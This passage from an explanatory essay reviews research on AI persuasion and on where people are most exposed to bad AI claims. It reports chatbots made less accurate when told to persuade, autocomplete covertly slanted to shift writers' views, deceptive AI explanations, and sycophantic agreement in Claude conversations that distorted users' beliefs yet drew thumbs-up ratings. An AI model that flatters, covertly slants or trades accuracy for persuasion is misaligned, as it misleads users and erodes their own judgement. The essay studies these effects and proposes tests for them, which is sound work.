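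### Chatbots that argue with facts

A chatbot can select facts on a much larger scale. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Hackenburg and colleagues later published the work in *Science*. The model argued for a set position over two to ten exchanges, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. (Maynard's study of nearly 77,000 people is presumably this one, but it cannot show that AI persuades better than human writers, because the written messages it used for comparison also came from AI.)

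The researchers gave the models one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. Instructing the models to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Strategies that produced more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim.

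Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims using a language model with web search. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84), and it rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the instructions and training that made chatbots more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%.

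They also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. The chatbot would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. That is roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims instead of 0.9, and 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7.

The chatbots' persuasiveness does not seem to have come from their false claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose slightly, by 2.5 percentage points, but it was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, false claims gave no extra advantage once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The chatbots may have made false claims because they ran out of true ones when they had to produce 25 facts in a few minutes.

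We can't tell from this whether participants noticed the false claims, because nobody asked them which claims they believed. The model with fabricated information moved opinions by 0.73 points less, which could be chance or the result of implausible claims being slightly less persuasive. The accuracy scores also don't measure slant, because a chatbot that gave 15 true facts for one side and none for the other would score 100%.

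An argument limited to true statements may persuade people less when few facts support its conclusion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for or against it. They found that people were not inherently less susceptible to arguments for the theory than to arguments against it. But the model became far less effective at promoting the theories when the researchers told it to give only accurate information.

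True facts usually support both sides of a tax policy debate, but few support a false conspiracy theory. The makers of the new tablet can argue more easily from true facts, because strokes really did fall. The instruction to be accurate may also have made the model less likely to argue for a conspiracy at all, so the result does not isolate the effect of selecting facts.

### Suggestions that finish a sentence

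Autocomplete suggestions are harder to recognise as persuasion than a chatbot's arguments, because they appear as a continuation of the user's own sentence. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a thousand of them had a writing assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested text whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly set it to favour one side.

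Writers who used the assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a later survey, 45% of those who used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers.

Few of the writers noticed the slant, although 86% of the complete sentences that the assistant suggested supported the intended side. Only 10% of the writers who shared the assistant's opinion, and 30% of those who did not, disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". As with flattery, people noticed bias more often when it went against their own views. But the question combined two judgements, so a writer who found the suggestions reasonable but one-sided might still have agreed.

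The experiment also had no balanced assistant for comparison. It therefore measured how often users accepted a slanted assistant as balanced (F, in signal detection terms), but not how often they would accept a balanced one (H). Users may have been unable to tell the difference, or they may tend to judge any writing tool favourably.

Persuasive arguments do not fully explain the effect. If the suggestions had gradually convinced people, their posts should have become more one-sided as they went on, but Jakesch and colleagues found a difference from the first sentence. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. With an opinionated assistant, writers turned from recalling their own ideas to evaluating and developing the ideas on the screen. Someone working this way could judge every suggestion carefully and still never think of the arguments the assistant left out.

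Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others tested newer models and published the results in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 participants. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those whose assistant favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. The shift occurred even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing, which had less effect.

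In the second experiment, the researchers measured the attitudes of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's side, while those of unaided writers did not change. According to Dolan, most people who received biased suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

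Some participants in the second experiment read a warning before writing, and others read an explanation of the bias afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News, in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, that this was surprising because similar messages had given people "immunity" against misinformation in earlier research. If warnings protect people from false claims but not from slanted ones, that would be a real difference between the two dimensions.

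However, the warnings may have been too vague. Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted* quotes the paper's comparison of them to ChatGPT's brief notice that it can make mistakes. A notice like that directs attention to facts, which were not the main problem. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had warned people about bias, but a writer would still not know from that which arguments were missing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr roughly halved a chatbot's influence by showing people its actual instructions, so a warning that identified which side the assistant favoured might work better. Williams-Ceci suggests placing warnings next to the biased suggestions.

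### Slant in summaries

Summarising means choosing what to include, even when nobody is trying to persuade. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested search-page AI summaries that stressed either the harms or the benefits of an issue. People's attitudes moved towards the summary they saw. They trusted both kinds about equally and found the ones about harms slightly more useful.

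Both kinds of summary were slanted, in opposite directions, so readers' equal trust in them could mean either that they noticed neither slant or that they noticed both. A balanced summary for comparison would have shown which explanation was right.

A reader can find what a summary leaves out by opening its sources. But *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment on AI summaries of product reviews, cites evidence that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links that follow.

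Summaries can also change the framing by accident. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries of news interviews and Amazon reviews with the originals. Most of the models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and versions of Llama, changed the framing in 14.5% to 16% of cases, and one small model, Phi-3-mini, did so in 34.5%. These models are all old now, and current ones may do better. In the news interviews, neutral passages became negative about as often as negative ones became neutral. A developer who checked only the average tone of thousands of summaries could therefore miss changes that would mislead someone reading a single summary.

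*Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) measured framing in news summaries and found raised levels in science and public health, where readers would normally expect neutral language. The usual tests of summary quality largely miss changes in framing.

### Explanations that do not support their conclusion

People do examine some aspects of an argument. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, had 1,192 Americans rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then gave its verdict on each, with or without an explanation written by GPT-3, and participants could revise their ratings. Half of the verdicts were wrong. A version of the study appeared at the CHI conference in 2025.

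A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, but participants who had already rated a headline roughly correctly could only get slightly closer to the right rating when an honest explanation agreed with them.

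The researchers also judged whether each explanation, if true, would establish the verdict. One explanation cited Newsmax's vocal support for Donald Trump and its hiring of his former campaign manager as evidence for a headline saying the broadcaster planned to expand. Both things could be true of a broadcaster with no plans to expand. When the logic of a deceptive explanation was invalid, participants believed the false headline 0.35 points less, a drop about as large as the rise an explanation typically produced.

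This suggests that readers notice when a conclusion does not follow, even if they cannot tell whether the facts are right. But the effect appeared only for false headlines. When the AI wrongly called a true headline false, invalid logic made no significant difference, and the estimate was in the opposite direction, with people misled more. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations accompanied different headlines, some of which may have been less believable to begin with.

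Researchers can also find it hard to tell true from false. An example in the paper treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The results above concern headlines, so this error does not affect them directly.

When a false headline came with a deceptive explanation, participants who considered themselves more knowledgeable about the headline believed it slightly more (by 0.18 points). Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a possible reason, but note that they did not test what participants actually knew.

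Checking an argument's logic could help readers notice some kinds of slant. If a chatbot wrote "Strokes fell from 6 in 100 to 4 in 100, so the new tablet is better", a reader might object that this depends on the side effects. But if it gave only the stroke figures and let her conclude that the tablet is better, there would be no faulty step in the text for her to notice.

### Misleading news about vaccines

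Material that passes a fact-check can do more damage in total than material that fails one. In a 2024 *Science* paper on Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated that unflagged posts that encouraged doubt did 46 times more to discourage vaccination than posts fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* contrasts a false post about microchips in the vaccine with an accurate article about a young, healthy person who died after receiving it.

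The article misleads by omission and emphasis, although no fact-checker could mark the death it reports as false. It does not help readers judge how often such deaths occur, or how many healthy young people would have died in the same weeks without a vaccine.

According to MIT Sloan (2024), the unflagged content was less persuasive than the flagged misinformation but far more people saw it. The total effect of a group of posts is the number of views, V, multiplied by the average effect of each view, e. With u for unflagged posts and f for flagged ones,

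(V_u / V_f) × (e_u / e_f) = 46

If an unflagged post had half the effect per view, for example, unflagged posts must have had 92 times as many views.

Some unflagged posts may have contained falsehoods that fact-checkers missed, so the comparison is only roughly between true and false material. Flagging may also have limited how many people saw the false posts, in which case the low total partly reflects successful fact-checking. The posts were ordinary social media content rather than answers from AI, but a chatbot might spread accurate but misleading material in a similar way if its developer screens for false statements and does nothing about which true statements the chatbot selects.

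### Whether people guard facts better than framing

In the vaccine study, misinformation persuaded people more per view than unflagged content did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people were more watchful about facts than about framing. The false posts may have made more alarming claims, so this doesn't prove that readers were less careful with them. Lay readers also called 87% of GPT-3's low-accuracy medical answers valid, which leaves little room for them to do worse at judging framing.

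People can also notice framing. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) took the most divisive headlines from a larger set and used AI to reword them in neutral language. Participants found the originals intensely biased, and rewording made readers of opposing political views more receptive to the headlines. The originals were much more obviously slanted than a writing assistant's suggestions, though, and participants had a reason to look for bias in them.

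None of these experiments measured vigilance about both inaccurate facts and slanted framing in the same people and on the same subject, which a fair comparison would require. Writers judged whether an assistant's suggestions were balanced, but not whether they were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the accuracy of the chatbots' claims, but not whether participants could recognise an inaccurate claim or a one-sided conversation. McNeil and co-authors changed only the wording. Danry and colleagues varied the truth of the AI's verdicts and the logic of its explanations, but not the framing.

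The tablet shows what such a comparison would involve. Each participant would read several descriptions of different treatments, some accurate and some with a false number, and some complete and some with an important side effect missing. They would then say whether each description was accurate, and whether it left out anything important. The same formula gives a separate d′ for each dimension, from the accurate and false descriptions in one case and the complete and incomplete ones in the other. People guard facts better if

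G = d′(accuracy) − d′(framing)

is above zero. The result would depend heavily on the materials, because "nobody has a stroke" is easier to catch than "3 in 100". One solution is to choose false numbers and omissions that change the decisions of unsuspecting readers by the same amount.

Domains would then differ if G were larger for, say, supplements than for investments, but the existing figures can't show whether it is. In the Bayreuth experiment, the chatbot could truthfully promote one fund by stressing its low fixed fee and the other by stressing its low percentage fee. Investors accepted a smaller share of the neutral chatbot's bad recommendations than lay readers did of GPT-3's poor medical answers, but the two tasks were too different for a fair comparison. The investors had all the figures they needed to work out which fund was better, while a patient who has never heard about the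 fainting can't take it into account.

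## Where people are most exposed to claims from AI

Someone who accepts a bad answer about her blood pressure tablets can lose far more than someone who accepts a bad tip about tomatoes. The domain in which people scrutinise AI least is therefore not necessarily the one in which it does them the most harm. Exposure, the expected harm from bad claims in a domain, is the product of four quantities:

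E = N × s × a × h

N is the number of claims people receive from AI, s is the share of those claims that are false or slanted, a is the share of the false or slanted claims that people accept, and h is the average harm from accepting one. Vigilance lowers a but does not change N, s or h.

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe a year of claims made to a group of people who are very sceptical of claims about health and much less sceptical of claims about everyday matters.

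| Invented example | N | s | a | h | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | £200 | £4,000 |
| Finance | 400 | 10% | 30% | £150 | £1,800 |
| Everyday conversation | 10,000 | 10% | 80% | £1 | £800 |

These people reject 80% of bad medical claims and only 20% of bad everyday ones, but the medical claims still cause five times as much total harm. They would have to reject 96% of bad medical claims to make the two totals equal.

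A few serious cases could reverse the order. Suppose that four of the 800 bad everyday claims the group accepts cost £1,000 each, because they were remarks like "that capsule can replace your tablets", made during a chat about something else. The total for everyday conversation would then be about £4,800, more than the total for health.

### How many claims people receive

In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) provide the best direct comparison of chatbot use for health and finance. They split the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 US users from July to October 2025 into about 395,000 single-topic conversations. About 43,100 (10.9%) were about finance and 41,500 (10.5%) about health. The users volunteered their histories for payment, so they may not be typical, and the finance total includes business finance and tax as well as personal savings. Still, the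 study gives no reason to think that people ask chatbots about money much less than about their health.

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about healthcare, and that more than 40 million people send one every day. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) cites the company's figure of more than 230 million people asking health and wellness questions each week. The 5% is about half the share that Wang and colleagues found, but OpenAI counted messages rather than conversations and may have defined health more narrowly.

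Everyday conversation is harder to count. OpenAI's 2025 study of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations, which Social Media Today summarised, found that about 70% had nothing to do with work. Three categories (practical guidance, seeking information and writing) made up about 77%, but they cut across medical, financial and casual use. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, point out that "practical guidance" includes both questions about symptoms and questions about religious practice.

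Among the things people do with ChatGPT, "expressing" comes closest to casual talk. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines it as stating views or feelings without seeking any information or action. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Over three years, expressing grew from a few percent of conversations to about a fifth or more in every country. The participants did paid online work and two thirds were men, so the figures do not describe whole populations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) classified 16.7% of the Australian conversations in a public collection as self-expression.

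Small talk may also make up a larger share of heavy users' conversations. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), casual conversation was the main category whose share grew as people used the chatbot more, although some participants had instructions about what to discuss.

But a domain with many conversations may not contain many claims. A chatbot may respond to someone's bad day with sympathy and one suggestion, but answer a question about a diagnosis with a dozen statements of fact. The domains also overlap. SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* reports that 16% of US adults polled in early 2026 had used AI for information or advice about mental health in the past year. Some of those conversations could count as either health or everyday talk.

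### How many of the claims are bad

Users' reports are a poor guide to how many of AI's claims are bad, because people can report only the errors they notice. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, describe a Gallup survey in which 11% of recent users said AI had given them health advice they believed was unsafe. EMARKETER's *More consumers turn to AI for health as cost, access issues persist* mentions research in which popular chatbots gave problematic medical advice about half the time. If half of ordinary answers were that bad, nearly every regular user would have received one within a month. Either the researchers' questions were harder than ordinary ones, or users miss most of the problems. A domain where users are bad at spotting errors would look safer in surveys like Gallup's.

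Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, instead looked for signs of harm in real conversations. Sharma and McCain were working at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, when they published the study. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, and used Claude models to rate them so as to protect users' privacy. The models looked for three ways in which a conversation might mislead or displace the user's own judgement:

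- It could distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming that relatives are spying on them.
- The user could hand over moral judgements, for example by asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- The user could hand over personal decisions, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of these. The rate was about 5% for health and wellness, about 5% for society and culture, and below 1% for software development. Sharma and colleagues do not discuss a rate for finance, but financial decisions were among the more common ones that users handed over.

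Severe potential to distort beliefs was rare, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 a day. In 0.048% of conversations there were signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% there were signs that a user had acted against their own values. Both figures are probably too low, because people who later regret a decision seldom return to the conversation to say so.

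The 8% and 5% reflect both bad claims and users' readiness to accept claims, so they are not estimates of s. Someone who keeps asking "what should I do?" and follows every answer can count as handing over decisions even if the advice is good. The rates also depend on where the models drew the line between mild and moderate. More than 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale that allows many disagreements about this line.

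In the study, conversations that threatened to distort someone's beliefs most often did so through flattering agreement, and rarely through outright fabrication. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt. A user can't look up whether her sister resents her the way she could look up the dose of a drug.

### What people say and what they do

Polls suggest that few people fully trust AI on health or money, though many use it anyway. Gallup and the financial firm Edward Jones surveyed 5,075 US adults in spring 2026. According to an Associated Press report in The Commercial Record, only 3% had a great deal of confidence in AI's expertise in managing money. Yet about 1 in 5 of those who had sought financial advice in the past year had used AI.

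These two figures conflict less than they appear to, because the first describes all adults and the second only people who sought advice. About 3 in 10 adults had at least some confidence in AI, so most of its users may have trusted it moderately. Use also depends on more than confidence. About 8 in 10 adults had at least some confidence in financial advisers, but only about a third of advice-seekers consulted one, perhaps because advisers cost more.

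The health poll gives clearer evidence that people act on answers they do not fully trust. Gallup and the health organisation West Health surveyed more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025. Raynes and Maese report that 33% of recent users trusted AI's health information, 34% distrusted it and only 4% strongly trusted it. But 14% said the information had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider in the past 30 days, so at least 10% of recent users skipped a visit without strongly trusting it. Some of these visits may have been unnecessary, so the 14% figure does not measure how many people were harmed.

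People may also use a source they distrust because they trust themselves to catch its mistakes. The health research organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of US adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Of these monthly users, 69% were confident they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot, compared with 51% of people who used it occasionally or never. The monthly users' greater confidence may not reflect a better ability to spot errors, since lay readers in the GPT-3 experiment accepted poor medical answers nearly as often as good ones.

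General suspicion of AI companies is also common. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) cites a CNN poll in which 69% of Americans trusted these companies only a little, or not at all, to do what is best for users. This suspicion may not reduce acceptance of AI claims much, since investors in the Bayreuth experiment got little protection from knowing that a bank had an interest in their choice.

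Commercial surveys have covered harm more directly, but they are weak evidence. In July 2026 the comparison site Uswitch published a survey of 2,000 British adults. In it, 18% said they had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without checking it with anyone else. Among the 837 who had sought advice from AI, 23% said that wrong advice had caused them a real problem. Of those, 25% reported a financial loss, 24% a health scare and 21% a damaged relationship. These are only about 48, 46 and 40 people, too few to rank the domains by harm.

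El Issa's *Data* describes a survey for the finance site NerdWallet that included 496 Americans who had asked a chatbot about money. Of the 27% who acted on the advice, 29% (about 39 people) said it had hurt their finances and 39% (about 52 people) said it had helped. They may have been wrong about the cause, since some would have gained or lost money anyway. Both companies compete with chatbots for people's questions about money, which gives them a reason to emphasise the risks.

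### Who else does the checking

A bad claim does no harm if somebody else catches it in time. Developers can use safety training to reduce the share of bad claims that reach users, though it seems to affect some subjects more than others. Google DeepMind's researchers suggested, for example, that safety training had made Gemini more cautious about supplements than about investments.

Personal conversations are harder to protect in this way because users often like the replies that mislead them. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, including those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average only when a user had handed over a decision or judgement and there were signs that it had gone wrong. A developer who relied on ratings would therefore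 miss the false beliefs.

Developers also train chatbots with preference models, which predict the answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented prompts that tended to produce worrying answers, such as a direct verdict on a moral question. They generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and had the preference model choose the best. The answers it chose were about as likely to be worrying as answers picked at random. Training with this model would probably not make such answers much more common, but it would not eliminate them.

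Professional regulation mostly protects people who see a professional as well as using AI. Certified financial planners in the US have a legal duty to give the advice that best fits the client, a duty that chatbots don't have. Many people who use AI for health questions have a second chance to catch a mistake because they also see a doctor. In Gallup's survey, 59% of recent users had researched a question with AI before visiting a doctor, and 56% had done so afterwards.

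Fewer people have this protection in finance, and those who use AI most seem least likely to have it. In the Edward Jones poll, about a quarter of Generation Z and millennial advice-seekers had used AI, compared with 7% of baby boomers. Just 14% of Generation Z and 21% of millennials had consulted a financial adviser, compared with 55% of baby boomers. Protection is also uneven in health. Among recent users with household incomes below $24,000, 32% said they had used AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those with incomes of $180,000 or more.

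Nobody has a professional duty to check a chatbot's opinion of a user's brother. A friend might question it, but only if the user mentions it, and some people use a chatbot because they do not want to tell anyone. According to Uswitch, the British government is bringing chatbots under the Online Safety Act. That may reduce some harmful content, but it will not give users a second opinion on personal disputes.

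### Which domain is most exposed

Three points support the argument that casual use is the largest gap: people talk to chatbots about personal matters more than they used to, the rate of worrying conversations is highest there, and almost nobody else checks the answers. All three apply better to personal advice than to small talk. The 8% rate covers relationships and lifestyle, where people often ask for a verdict or a decision. There is no comparable rate for chats about football or holidays, and a mistake in those usually does little harm. Small talk matters mainly when it includes serious claims or builds trust that somebody later exploits, as romance scammers do.

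Personal advice could still cause less total harm than medical advice. Suppose people have three conversations about health for every one about relationships. At the rates Sharma and colleagues found, 15 health conversations would be worrying for every 8 about relationships. The average worrying conversation about relationships would then have to do nearly twice as much harm as one about health to make the totals equal. That is possible, since some users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, but people can die when a medical emergency is missed.

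Medicine is the strongest candidate for the largest total harm from wrong AI answers. People ask AI a huge number of medical questions, lay readers often miss plausible errors, and some users skip appointments because of what they read. The main objection is that doctors catch many of the mistakes and that many questions are not dangerous. In Gallup's survey, 59% of recent users had asked about nutrition or exercise, about as many as had asked about symptoms. The average harm from a wrong answer may therefore be small, even though the worst cases are very serious.

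Finance is the hardest area to rank because nobody seems to have measured how much of the financial advice in ordinary chatbot conversations is bad. Financial advice was about as common as health advice in the logs, and fewer people have a professional to correct mistakes about money than about health. Companies also have a direct reason to slant the advice. If banks and shops use their own chatbots to advise customers, the share of bad advice could rise quickly without any model becoming less capable. Losses can take years to appear, so surveys of users would be slow to show the increase.

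On present evidence, health is the subject most likely to account for the largest total harm, while personal advice has the least protection relative to its risks. This ranking could change. In Claude users' feedback from late 2024 to late 2025, the rate of worrying conversations rose even within the riskiest subjects. The mix of people giving feedback may have changed, so the rise does not show that Claude became worse.

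### What developers should test

A serious problem in one domain can barely change the overall average. About 40% of the conversations in Sharma and colleagues' sample were about software, where the rate of worrying conversations was below 1%. If relationships made up 5% of all conversations and their rate doubled from 8% to 16%, the overall rate would rise by only 0.4 percentage points. Developers should therefore report results by subject, including finance as a separate subject. Sharma and colleagues have published their rating instructions, which would help other developers produce comparable figures. Scoring the chatbot's behaviour separately from the user's would make it easier to distinguish bad advice from users' readiness to accept it.

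Tests of factual accuracy would miss much of the distortion found in those ratings, because agreement with the user was a far more common cause than fabrication. One way to test for such agreement is to describe the same quarrel to a chatbot twice, once from each person's side. If it says each person was right, it fails, even if every factual statement in its replies is correct.

A similar comparison could reveal slant in financial and medical answers. Testers could ask an AI about two funds or two medicines, with and without an instruction to favour one, and count the costs and side effects it leaves out each time. An expert would first have to list what a fair answer should mention, so that testers could identify omissions.

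Most conversations that threatened to distort a user's beliefs became more extreme as they went on, with the user building on each confirmation from the chatbot. A test that scores only the first reply would miss this. It would also miss a serious medical claim that a chatbot makes 20 minutes into a chat about gardening, when the user has not asked a medical question and the chatbot's medical safeguards may be less likely to apply.
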